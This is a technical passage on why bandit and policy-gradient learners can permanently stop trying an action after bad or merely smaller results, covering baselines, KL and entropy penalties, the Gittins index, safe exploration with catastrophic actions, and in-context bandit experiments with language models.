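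### What one result does

The learner keeps a number θ for each action, called its preference, and takes the action with a probability proportional to e^θ. After taking an action with probability p and getting a result r, it adds η(1 − p)r to that action's preference, where η is the learning rate. It subtracts ηqr from the preference of each other action, where q is that other action's probability.

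Let π be the probability of the risky action when there are only two. A result r from the risky action raises its preference by η(1 − π)r and lowers the safe action's by the same amount. The difference between the two preferences is the log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), so

change in log-odds after a result r from the risky action = 2ηr(1 − π)

change in log-odds after a result s from the safe action = −2ηsπ

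Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0, η is 0.25 and both actions start equally likely. The first result of −1 from the risky action lowers its log-odds by 0.25. As π falls, 1 − π approaches 1, and each later punishment lowers the log-odds by almost 0.5. After 20 punishments the log-odds are −8.8, and the learner takes the risky action about once in 6,800 draws. Each further punishment makes the expected wait for the next risky action about 65 per cent longer, the same growth rate as for UCB1 with its original bonus. After 50 punishments, the expected wait is about 22 billion draws.

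This avoidance is never permanent, because a reward of 0 from the safe action leaves π unchanged. But recovery is slow even if the risky action now gives a reward of +1 every time. The first good result only shortens the expected wait for the next risky action from 6,800 rounds to 4,100, and the learner needs about 17,000 rounds on average to get back to even odds.

A learner that picks its own actions takes much longer to reach this state, because it tries the action less and less often. It would need about 10,500 rounds on average to collect 20 punishments, and in a million rounds it would take the action only about 30 times. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a related limit for payoffs between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of at most 1/2. Over n rounds, the chance that a given action's preference ever falls below −ln(n/δ) is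 at most δ. The preference is therefore unlikely to fall faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas imposed punishments lower it in proportion to their number.

### Getting stuck without a punishment

Now suppose the safe action always gives a reward of +1 and the risky one always gives +2. The risky action is better and never gives a bad result. Yet every time the learner takes the safe action, the +1 makes that action more likely and the risky one less likely.

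How much this matters depends on the size of the update. Under the plain gradient described above, the log-odds fall by 2ηπ, which shrinks along with π. The natural gradient variant corrects for how strongly each preference affects the probabilities. In a bandit, it adds ηr/p to the preference of the action taken and leaves the others alone. Dividing by the probability p, called importance weighting, compensates for how rarely the learner sees results from unlikely actions. Each safe result then lowers the log-odds by at least η, however small π has become.

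The table shows the probability of the risky action if the learner happens to take the safe one every time, starting from even odds with η = 0.25.

| Safe results in a row | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 4% |
| 100 | 2% | 6 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |

Under the plain gradient, π, the probability of taking the risky action, falls roughly like 2/t after t rounds. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the learner always tries the risky action eventually. The chance that it takes the safe action in each of the first 100 rounds is about 2 in 10,000. Under the natural gradient, π falls exponentially, so the sum is finite and the learner has a 7.7 per cent chance of never trying the risky action. This figure is the product of the probabilities of taking the safe action in every round.

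Trying the better action once would make the learner switch to it immediately. If that action's probability π were one in a thousand, importance weighting would turn one result of +2 into a rise of 500 in its log-odds. The learner's estimate of the gradient is right on average, but that average includes rare, very large corrections that a stuck learner never receives.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond variance reduction* that a natural-gradient learner can get stuck in this way with positive probability. They also simulated a problem that produces the same updates, in which the two actions had payoffs of 1 and 0 and the learner added 1 to each payoff before updating. They tested three step sizes, with 100 runs of 200 rounds each. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs settled on the worse action. Larger steps also made the learner settle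 sooner.

### Committal rates

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn this comparison into a general test. If a learner takes the same action in every round and the combined probability of all the other actions falls like 1/t^α after t rounds, its committal rate is α. The rate is 1 for the plain gradient and infinite for the natural gradient, because under the natural gradient that probability falls exponentially.

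They prove that a method can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate for every inferior action is at most 1. Above 1, the other actions' probabilities have a finite sum over time, so the learner may keep choosing the inferior action forever. A low rate isn't sufficient, since a learner that never updates has a rate of 0.

When the learner can calculate the gradient exactly, the natural gradient converges to the best action exponentially fast, and the plain gradient only at a rate of 1/t. When the learner has to estimate the gradient from samples, only the natural gradient can fail to reach the best action. Mei and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods faces this trade-off between speed and reliability, unless the method has information beyond the sampled results about which actions are good. Their theorems assume that each action always gives the same payoff,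 so the failures do not depend on noisy rewards.

They use the result to explain why practical methods such as PPO, which they treat as relatives of the natural gradient, often give very different results when only the random seed changes. PPO differs from the method in the theorems, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. As a remedy, they analyse running several learners independently and keeping the best. If each learner has a one-in-five chance of getting stuck, the chance that all five get stuck is about 3 in 10,000.

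The much older Narendra-Shapiro algorithm can also get stuck. In the version described in *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (2015), the learner chooses between two actions that either succeed or fail. After a success, it moves the probability of the action it took a fraction of the remaining distance towards 1, and after a failure it changes nothing. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* proves that if this fraction is constant, the learner settles on the worse action with positive probability.

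If the fraction shrinks like C/n in round n instead, the outcome depends on C. Suppose the worse action succeeds with probability p and the learner keeps taking it. The other action's probability then falls roughly like 1/n^(Cp), which has an infinite sum only if C is at most 1/p. *How fast is the bandit?* has a result that agrees with this: when the better action succeeds at least twice as often as the worse one, the learner always finds it for C as large as 1/p. Raising C speeds up learning, but if C is too large, the learner can fail to find the better action.

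### What a baseline changes

A baseline is a number b that the learner subtracts from each result before it updates. For the two-action learner with the plain gradient, the expected change in log-odds in one round is

π × 2η(1 − π)(r − b) − (1 − π) × 2ηπ(s − b) = 2ηπ(1 − π)(r − s)

where r and s are the payoffs of the risky and safe actions. The baseline cancels, so it has no effect on the average direction of learning. It does affect what each single result does, and a learner that samples one action at a time can get stuck because of that.

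In the example with payoffs of 2 and 1, a baseline of 0 makes the learner more likely to repeat its last action, whichever it was. With a baseline of 1, a safe result changes nothing. With a baseline of 1.5, a risky result counts as +0.5 and a safe one as −0.5, so both make the risky action more likely and the learner can't get stuck. With a baseline of 3, both results count as punishments, so the learner becomes less likely to repeat its last action. Mei and colleagues note that a natural-gradient learner with a baseline above every payoff can keep changing its action probabilities forever without converging.

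For a policy-gradient learner with a fixed baseline, adding 10 to every payoff has the same effect as lowering the baseline by 10. The learner becomes more committal, meaning it moves faster towards always taking one action, whereas a greedy learner that compares running averages does not. Whether a result acts as a punishment for the policy-gradient learner depends on the baseline.

Chung and colleagues show that the variance of the updates, which baselines are usually meant to reduce, doesn't explain which learners get stuck. They used three actions with fixed payoffs of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the learner with probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 per cent. They compared baselines half a unit above and half a unit below the minimum-variance baseline. These two have equal variance, but some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while every run with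 the higher one reached the best. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also got stuck, because that baseline can lie below the second-best payoff, and then taking the second-best action makes the learner more likely to take it again.

The effect extends beyond bandits. In a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, the nearer rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contained a goal worth 1. Natural-gradient learners with low baselines settled on a behavior sooner and tended to get stuck. Those with the lowest baseline reached no goal within the time limit.

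A common baseline is the policy's current average payoff. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that using it lowers the natural gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1. If a learner takes one action almost all the time, its average payoff nearly equals that action's payoff. Subtracting the baseline then leaves a difference close to zero, so repeating the action barely increases its probability. With a suitably shrinking learning rate, the learner reaches the best action with probability one.

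In the proof, the baseline and the learning rate both depend on the true average payoffs, which a real learner would have to estimate. Recovery can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average payoff of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95, and the learner started with an 88 per cent probability of taking the second-best. The best action's payoffs were very noisy, with half about −2 and half about +4. The learner stayed with the second-best action for about eight million rounds before moving to the best.

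Another remedy is to choose actions with a separate rule instead of the policy that is learning. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient then works with any bounded baseline, provided the rule gives each action enough probability. The smallest probability must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. A schedule of 1/t^(1/3) meets this condition, but 1/t does not, even though it guarantees that every action keeps being retried. The extra exploration is needed because importance weighting makes results from rare actions very noisy.

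### How long a certain recovery can take

For the plain gradient, *Small steps no more* proves that the learner's probability of taking the best action approaches 1 at any constant learning rate, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves the same for a continuous-time version. However large the learning rate, the factor 1 − π slows the updates as the learner commits to one action, so it can't keep taking only that action forever.

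*Small steps no more* simulated learners choosing among four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. With learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs soon settled on the best action. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best action after a million rounds, and at 1,000, three were. Those rates are very large, but the results show that the theorem guarantees little about a finite run. Chung and colleagues likewise found that plain-gradient learners with a negative baseline could stay near the worse action, although they also proved that such learners eventually leave it.

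In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) find that with two actions, the learning rate has a sharp threshold proportional to the gap between the actions' average rewards. Below the threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds on every problem, while above it, regret on some problems grows like a power of that number. A designer who doesn't know the gap can't be sure of choosing a learning rate below the threshold.

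With more actions, the safe learning rate can be much smaller. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a problem with two good actions that are nearly equal and many others that are much worse. As the learner moves away from the bad actions, the two good ones gain probability, but chance makes one gain faster. By the time the bad actions have negligible probability, the learner takes one of the good actions nearly all the time. If that is the worse of the two, the better one's probability must then recover from close to zero.

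Lattimore proves that this makes regret grow in proportion to the length of the run, even for very long runs, unless the learning rate is at most on the order of the gap squared. His proof is for a continuous-time approximation, which he believes is accurate but does not prove to be. The loss per round is small because the two good actions are similar.

His guarantee for small learning rates requires a rate of at most 0.000044 when the gap is 0.1 and there are a million rounds. For ten actions, the resulting bound on regret is of the order of seven million, which is uninformative because a learner with average payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose at most one million over that many rounds. A designer can lower the learning rate to make the learner less likely to settle early on the wrong action, but may not have enough rounds to benefit.

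### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Developers often start from a policy that already works and penalise the learner for moving away from it. For a language model, this reference policy is usually the model as it was before training with rewards. The learner then maximises

average payoff − β × sum over actions of π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))

where π_ref(a) is the reference policy's probability of action a and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

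At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This means that r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must have the same value for every action, where r(a) is the action's average payoff. Rearranging gives

π(a) proportional to π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

Suppose the reference policy takes the risky action 10 per cent of the time, its payoff is 1 lower than the safe action's, and β is 0.1. The odds of taking it are then (0.1/0.9) × e^(−10), or about once in 200,000 draws. These odds depend on the payoff gap, not the number of punishments, so further punishments of the same size don't lower them. If payoffs are bounded, a learner at this optimum keeps some probability of taking every action that the reference policy sometimes takes, so it never avoids any of them permanently.

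Mei and colleagues use a formula of the same form for one exact step of the natural gradient, which multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηr) and rescales. After t steps, the multiplier is e^(ηtr). With η at 0.25, an unpenalised learner starting from the reference policy would therefore reach the penalised optimum for β = 0.1 after 40 exact steps, and the action's probability would continue to fall after that.

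The formula describes where training ends, not how quickly a learner returns from below the floor. For the two-action learner with the plain gradient, the expected change in log-odds per round is

2ηπ(1 − π) × [payoff gap + β × (reference log-odds − current log-odds)]

where the payoff gap is the risky action's payoff minus the safe action's. The second term pulls the learner back towards the reference policy, but the factor π makes the pull weak exactly when the action has become rare. Take the learner that had 20 punishments, and suppose the risky action has since become as good as the safe one. With β = 0.1 and the same reference policy, the penalty would need about 11,000 rounds to double the action's probability from one in 6,800. Even this assumes that the learner calculates the penalty exactly in every round.

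The reference policy can also carry over an earlier mistake. If it takes a good action once in a million draws, the penalty works against raising that probability. An action with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

### An entropy bonus

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. A bonus of τ times the entropy has the same effect as a penalty for leaving a reference policy that takes all actions equally often, with τ in place of β. The optimal policy then takes each action with probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the action's true average payoff. This is the softmax rule from earlier with temperature τ, except that it uses true payoffs instead of estimates.

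The table compares the two when there are only two actions and one has a payoff 1 lower than the other. The reference policy again takes the worse action 10 per cent of the time.

| β or τ | Reference penalty | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 25 draws | once in 4 |
| 0.1 | once in 200,000 | once in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | once in 4 billion | once in 490 million |

The entropy bonus gives the higher floor here only because it starts from even odds instead of one to nine. It also does not inherit a reference policy's mistakes. Both floors fall exponentially as the payoff gap grows, so they protect an action least when its punishments have been severe. When the gap is small, they make the learner take the worse action far more often than exploration requires. With τ at 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the learner takes the worse of two actions 27 per cent of the time for as long as the bonus lasts.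 Chung and colleagues also object that a bonus that keeps the policy from settling on a bad action keeps it from settling fully on the best one.

An entropy bonus also speeds up learning when the gradients are exact. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates a 2020 theorem that, with the bonus added to the objective, the plain gradient method approaches the new objective's optimum exponentially fast. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that has to estimate its gradients from sampled actions.

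The bonus wastes more of the learner's choices when most actions are useless, because it supports every action equally. With one good action, 999 others whose reward is 1 lower, and τ at 0.1, the learner spends 4.3 per cent of its choices on the useless ones. A reference policy that gives them little probability avoids most of this waste, which matters for a system that can produce a vast number of responses, nearly all of them nonsense.

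## When is never retrying the right choice?

Researchers usually judge UCB1 and Thompson sampling over an endless run, and by that standard a learner that drops the better action for good has failed. A learner with a limited number of rounds left may do better to give up on an action, because retrying it risks a loss now and the information only helps in later rounds. Permanent avoidance can also be right when a single trial could do more damage than all the later rounds could make up for.

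### The Gittins index

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a payoff k rounds from now worth γ^k times as much as the same payoff today. It can represent impatience, or a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends after each round. In the second case, a γ of 0.9 means the run lasts ten rounds on average. *Lecture 5* (Goel and Goodman, 2009) gives the matching rule of thumb that someone planning T periods ahead should use a γ of about 1 − 1/T.

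The best policy for a Bayesian learner with such a discount needs only one number for each action, called its Gittins index. Imagine offering the learner a guaranteed payoff per round. The index is the guarantee at which it has no preference between accepting at once and trying the action at least once more, with the right to accept later. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, give an equivalent definition, which takes the highest value of this ratio over all rules for when to stop:

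expected discounted payoff before stopping / expected discounted number of rounds before stopping

Gittins and Jones proved in the 1970s that taking the action with the highest index in every round maximises the expected discounted payoff. The theorem does not cover actions whose payoffs change while the learner is not taking them.

The index of an uncertain action is higher than its expected reward, because the learner can keep the action if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the learner initially considers all success rates equally likely. *Gittens Index* (2019) reprints some of the index values Gittins published in 1979 for a discount factor of 0.75. The table extends these values to one more failure and adds values calculated the same way for a discount factor of 0.9.

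| Failures so far, with no successes | Expected payoff | Index, γ = 0.75 | Index, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

If the safe action gives a known reward of 0.35, a greedy learner quits the other action after one failure, because it then expects only 0.33 from it. An optimal learner quits after two failures if γ is 0.75 and after three if γ is 0.9. In both cases it quits for good because, as Goel and Goodman point out, taking the safe action doesn't change what the learner knows, so a learner that prefers it once will prefer it in every later round.

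The learner with γ at 0.9 quits even though it still assigns an 18 per cent chance to the risky action's success rate being above 0.35. It is still unsure whether the action is bad, but it expects to lose more by finding out than the answer is worth. If the true success rate is 0.5, one in eight of these learners will fail on their first three tries and quit, and some of the others will quit later. Judged by average payoff, they are wrong to avoid the action, but no other policy would have had a higher expected payoff given the information they had.

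*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows that for very patient learners, the Gittins index works like an upper confidence bound. Unlike UCB1's bonus, the index doesn't grow while the learner isn't trying an action, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner will try that action again.

### Incomplete learning

Economists call learning incomplete when there is a positive probability that the learner takes the best action only finitely many times. Rothschild (1974) showed that this can happen to a shop that experiments optimally with its prices. Banks and Sundaram (1992) and Brezzi and Lai (2000) obtained related results for other bandit problems. In general, an optimal learner that discounts future rewards can give up the best action forever.

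When the alternative is a known safe action, a long enough run of failures brings the uncertain action's index below the safe payoff for any discount factor below 1. An action that sometimes fails always has some chance of such a run.

When two actions are both uncertain, an optimal learner can abandon the better one for good, much as a greedy learner can, but by comparing indices instead of averages. Chakravorty and Mahajan report Kelly's result that an action's index approaches its true success rate as the learner keeps trying it. So if early failures push the better action's index below the worse action's true success rate, the worse action may keep the higher index forever.

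A more patient learner is less likely to abandon an action for good. Kelly also showed that as the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal policy approaches a rule of taking the action with the fewest failures so far and breaking ties in favour of the one with more successes. If two actions have success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, a learner following this limiting rule switches between them after each failure. It averages ten tries of the better action for every two of the worse one, so it never gives up either and eventually learns both success rates. However, it takes the worse action in a sixth of its rounds forever. For any fixed discount factor below 1, learning can still be incomplete.

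Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, describes three schools of researchers whose models have different aims. Robbins's school puts identifying the better action first and the reward lost in doing so second. The schools of Gittins and Berry weigh learning against earning reward, and the balance depends on the discount factor or the number of rounds. Never retrying an action can therefore be part of the best policy for these two schools, even when Robbins's school would count it as a failure.

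### The snake in the grass

De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, uses the Gittins index to explain why sensible people might seem too cautious. In his example, someone returning to camp sees the grass move and can either cross it, risking a snake bite, or take a long detour. They don't know how likely a snake is, and can find out whether one is there only by crossing. They face this choice repeatedly and maximise their expected discounted payoff.

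If they knew the probability of a snake, they should avoid the grass whenever it was above

critical probability = (payoff of a safe crossing − payoff of the detour) / (payoff of a safe crossing − payoff of a bite)

If a safe crossing costs nothing, the detour costs 1 and a bite costs 10, the critical probability is 10 per cent. When the probability is unknown, De Lara proves that the optimal policy has these properties:

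- The person switches from crossing to avoiding at most once and never switches back.
- They switch only after a bad outcome, because a good one never lowers the index.
- When they switch, their estimate of the danger is at least the critical probability.

The last property follows because the index is never lower than the expected payoff. When a person quits, the index of crossing is at or below the payoff of the detour, so the expected payoff of crossing must be too. If the true probability of a snake is 5 per cent, the average loss from crossing is only 0.5, and crossing is the better choice. But anyone who has quit estimates the probability at 10 per cent or more, at least double the true figure. People who keep crossing forever eventually estimate the probability correctly.

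This is the hot stove effect in a learner that makes no errors of reasoning. De Lara suggests that natural selection may have favoured such caution, and that the same model may help explain why many countries turned away from nuclear power after the 2011 accident in Japan. The proof shows that an optimal learner would display these biases, but not that human biases arose this way. Never switching back also depends on the danger staying constant, so a person who knows that snakes come and go with the seasons would have a reason to try again.

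### When one trial can be ruinous

An optimistic learner tries an uncertain action, assuming it will soon find out if the action is bad and can make up the loss later. If the harm is rare, the average payoff the learner has seen can be misleading. For example, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million, and a payoff of 1 otherwise, loses about 9 per try on average. But after 1,000 tries, 99.9 per cent of learners have seen only payoffs of 1.

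An action may also make later gains impossible. A trap is an action that does lasting damage, such as leaving the learner in a situation where every later payoff is poor. Most guarantees for exploration rules exclude traps, either by limiting the harm one action can do or by assuming that the learner can always return to where it was.

No learning rule can do well in every problem that contains traps. Liaw and Plaut (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Learning When Not to Learn*. One of two actions has an unlimited positive payoff and the other an unlimited negative one. If nothing distinguishes them, the learner can only guess. It needs other information, such as advice from a mentor, a rule that identifies dangerous actions in advance, or an action it knows is safe. A sensible compromise is to be optimistic about an uncertain action when finding out would do little harm, and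 pessimistic when it could do a lot. For instance, a learner can begin with actions it knows are safe and use their results to work out which others are safe.

Some AI safety researchers have modelled learners that can practise where catastrophes do no harm, such as in simulation or under human supervision. The learner must then choose an action for real use, one that almost never causes a catastrophe. Treating catastrophes as very large negative payoffs makes ordinary bandit methods extremely slow, because the number of trials they need grows with the square of the largest possible loss. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the learner may need a trillion times as many trials.

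The proposed remedy is to practise on situations that seem dangerous and to cap the penalty, so that the number of trials no longer depends on the size of the catastrophe. This works only if the learner's guess about where the danger lies gives every dangerous situation at least a fixed fraction of its true weight, and if some action carries no risk. In a harder version, an adversary picks the situations and the learner decides when to practise. Over T rounds, the number of practice rounds then grows in proportion to T^(5/6), ignoring other factors. For a million rounds, that is on the order of 100,000 practice rounds.

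### Learning with the option to abstain

Liaw and Plaut study a learner that has no mentor and cannot practise. In each round, it sees an n-dimensional input and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Committing means following a policy it acquired earlier, which gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit.

The learner knows in advance that committing has a positive payoff at the origin, which represents the most familiar input, and that the payoff changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Committing on an input near the origin can therefore do only slight harm, while committing on one 1,000 units away could have a payoff of almost −1,000L.

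Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary when the expected distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite. For some payoff functions, such as 1 minus L times the distance, any learner that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit rules begin by trying every action once, so on these functions their expected regret is infinite from the initial trials alone.

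They also prove that caution can't always succeed. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at a distance of T. Committing either always earns a reward of 1 or always incurs a loss of LT − 1. If the learner never commits, it misses a total reward of T in the first case, and if it commits even once, it loses about LT in the second. Whatever it does, its regret in one of the two cases is proportional to the number of rounds.

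Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T and abstains on every input outside it.
2. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of T^(−1/(n+2)), so that the payoff varies little within each.
3. In each cube, it commits and keeps a running average of the payoffs. It adds one margin for chance and another for the variation within the cube.
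4. If the average plus both margins falls below 0, it abstains in that cube for the rest of the run.

The learner is optimistic inside the region, where it keeps committing until the evidence shows that committing is harmful, and pessimistic outside it, where it never tests an input. With a million rounds, the radius is 13.8, so if L is 1, the average payoff for any input in the region is no worse than about −14. The learner will miss any inputs outside the region that have high payoffs. It gives up at most 1 on each of these, but it could lose far more by testing inputs there.

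For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of the order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × probability that an input lies beyond ln T

where σ measures the noise in the payoffs. The first part covers losses inside the region and the second covers opportunities missed outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round approaches 0.

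The guarantee is weak for runs of ordinary length. With a million rounds, one dimension and L + σ² equal to 1, the first part of the bound is about 1.9 million before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while a learner that always abstained could lose at most one million. More dimensions make the bound worse. The learner must also know L and σ, and if the true L is larger than it thinks, the trusted region contains greater dangers than the learner allows for. An action that ends the run needs a different model. Liaw and Plaut point out that no loss in theirs is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough run can absorb any finite loss.

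### A separate fear system

Animals also have to learn without being killed, and neuroscientists have proposed that a separate fear system helps them do this. In their model, one system learns from rewards and punishments together, while the other records only punishments and pushes the animal to withdraw. A large reward can outweigh a punishment in the first system, but it can't erase the record in the second. A weight between 0 and 1 sets fear's influence. It is high when recent outcomes have been surprising and falls as they become predictable.

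They simulated learners that had to find a goal in a grid with painful squares. Among the fixed weights they compared, 0.5 was the safest, but the learner reached the goal more slowly than with a lower weight. At 0.9, the learner did badly on both safety and speed, because fear kept it from finding the goal. A weight that adjusted to uncertainty was almost as safe as 0.5 and let the learner reach the goal in fewer steps.

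In another simulation, a T-shaped maze had a reward of 0.1 on one side and 1 on the other, but reaching the larger reward caused at least 0.5 in pain. A learner without the fear system went to each side about equally often. With a higher fixed weight, the learner explored the painful side less and the larger reward had less effect on its choices. Too much fear can therefore cause the same mistaken avoidance as an unlucky start.

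They then tested the idea on 28 people in virtual reality. Over 240 trials, the participants either touched a jellyfish or withdrew their hand, and a wrong choice was more likely to bring a painful shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the participants' choices had no effect on the shocks in the first half, but the right choice prevented most shocks in the second. Changing uncertainty had no statistically significant effect on their tendency to withdraw, as measured directly by their choices and reaction times, but a model with an adjustable fear weight fit the data better than one with a fixed weight.

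This is modest evidence for the theory. Uncertainty always fell from the first half to the second, so it's hard to tell from the experiment whether fear responded to uncertainty or simply faded with time. The researchers also accept that a single system that is more sensitive to punishment might produce similar behaviour.

### Is another trial worth its cost?

Whether avoidance is prudent depends on comparing the value of the information from another trial with the cost of getting it. Suppose an avoided action is good with probability p, and one trial would settle the matter. If it is good, it pays g more than the safe action in each of N rounds, counting the trial. If it is bad, the trial costs c and the learner goes back to the safe action. Trying it is worthwhile if

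p × g × N > (1 − p) × c

If p is 1 per cent and g is 1, a trial that risks a loss of 1 is worthwhile when more than 99 rounds remain. If the possible loss is 10,000, more than 990,000 rounds must remain. Someone who will face the choice ten times may therefore be right never to retry the action, but a company that faces it ten million times and shares the result across all its systems would be wrong to avoid it forever.

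When results are noisy, one trial isn't enough to show whether an action is good, so quitting is right when the action's Gittins index is below the safe payoff. In the earlier example with γ at 0.9, the index after one failure is 0.50 and the safe payoff is 0.35. A greedy learner that quits then gives up too early, even if the action later proves to be bad. After three failures the index is 0.30, which is below the safe payoff, so quitting is right even if the action is good.

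The calculation changes if a bad trial would end the run. Suppose the safe action is worth s per round compared with having no further rounds at all. A bad trial then costs s × N, so N appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels:

p × g > (1 − p) × s

With p at 1 per cent, g at 1 and s at 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.099. The learner should never try the action, however many rounds remain, unless it can find out more about the action without taking that risk.

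## Do language models stop trying an option after bad results in the same conversation?

A language model can learn from results without any change to its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, by using a record of earlier choices and payoffs in its prompt. When models choose repeatedly in this way, they often settle on one action early and ignore a better one for the rest of the run. It is harder to show that bad results cause this, because many models never try the better action.

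### A bandit task in a prompt

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave models a choice of five buttons. The prompt described the task, the number of rounds and the results so far, and the model chose the next button. A program then drew a reward of 1 or 0 and added it to the results. The reward was 1 with probability 0.6 for the best button and 0.4 for each of the others.

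Total payoffs over 100 rounds are too noisy to separate good learners from bad ones, so the researchers counted suffix failures, which are runs in which the learner never takes the best action from some round to the end. The table counts runs in which the learner never takes it in the second half.

| Learner | Runs that never took the best action in the second half | Rounds in which it took the action with the highest average |
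|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 48% | 100% |
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, given each button's average | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, given averages, a hint to explore and room to reason | 0% | 69% |

The figures for GPT-4 come from only ten runs each, and five failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 24 to 76 per cent. But in a longer test of the plain prompt, with 20 runs of 500 rounds, more than 60 per cent of runs also got stuck. The prompt in the last row was the only one that worked, and it still did well in 40 runs of 200 rounds, with 3 per cent suffix failures. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button instead of a choice, it avoided suffix failures but kept pressing all the buttons about equally often, so it made little use of what it had learned.

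A suffix failure doesn't prove that the avoidance is permanent, because the record is finite. The measure also doesn't distinguish a learner that tried the best action and dropped it from one that never tried it, and only the first can have avoided the action because of bad results.

### What later models do

The models in that experiment date from 2023. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and counted how many different actions each model tried. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried 65 per cent of the buttons when they could reason first, and hardly any new ones after round 10. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25 per cent. Most of the buttons these models neglected were ones they had never tried, so bad results from those buttons can't have been the reason.

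In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model. In each of 50 rounds, the model passed an arithmetic question to one of two helpers, one of which answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Over 30 runs, all three models tended to choose the better helper in nearly every round or in almost none. The bandit algorithm UCB mostly chose the better helper while still testing the other.

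Other models have shown the same rigidity. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose 100 times between two planets, each with a 25 per cent chance of yielding gold. At the least random setting, each model chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. After finding nothing, the Gemini and DeepSeek models switched planets only 3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 9 per cent. These models were slow to react to bad results, unlike a learner that quits an option after one or two. Since the planets were equally good, sticking to one did not reduce the gold a model could expect to find. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first.

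Some newer models explore well when the task is easy. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three actions with fixed payoffs, so trying each action once was enough to find the best. When the actions had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost no more reward than UCB1. Qwen3-32B came close, while OLMo-3.1-32B lost two to three times as much.

None of these experiments measured suffix failures in the flagship models of autumn 2026, so we can't infer how often those models have them from the rates for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

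### Do losses have a different effect from smaller gains?

Austin and colleagues also tested whether the sign of the feedback matters. The three actions gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25 in one version and −25, −50 and −75 in another, so the gaps between them were the same. The models tried more of the actions when the rewards were negative, except where they had already tried all three with positive rewards.

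To find the payoff at which behavior changes, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its payoff from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. For Qwen3 and OLMo, the probability of switching on the next turn rose sharply when the payoff fell below zero. Gemini showed this effect only in one clothing-recommendation task.

A learner whose estimates all start near zero would behave the same way. Negative rewards can therefore keep a model from settling too early. But every action in the negative version gave negative rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a safe action gives 0 and a better but riskier one sometimes gives a loss. The hot stove effect would appear in that case. The experiment also used only ten runs per condition in the main comparison and 20 in the test of single payoffs.

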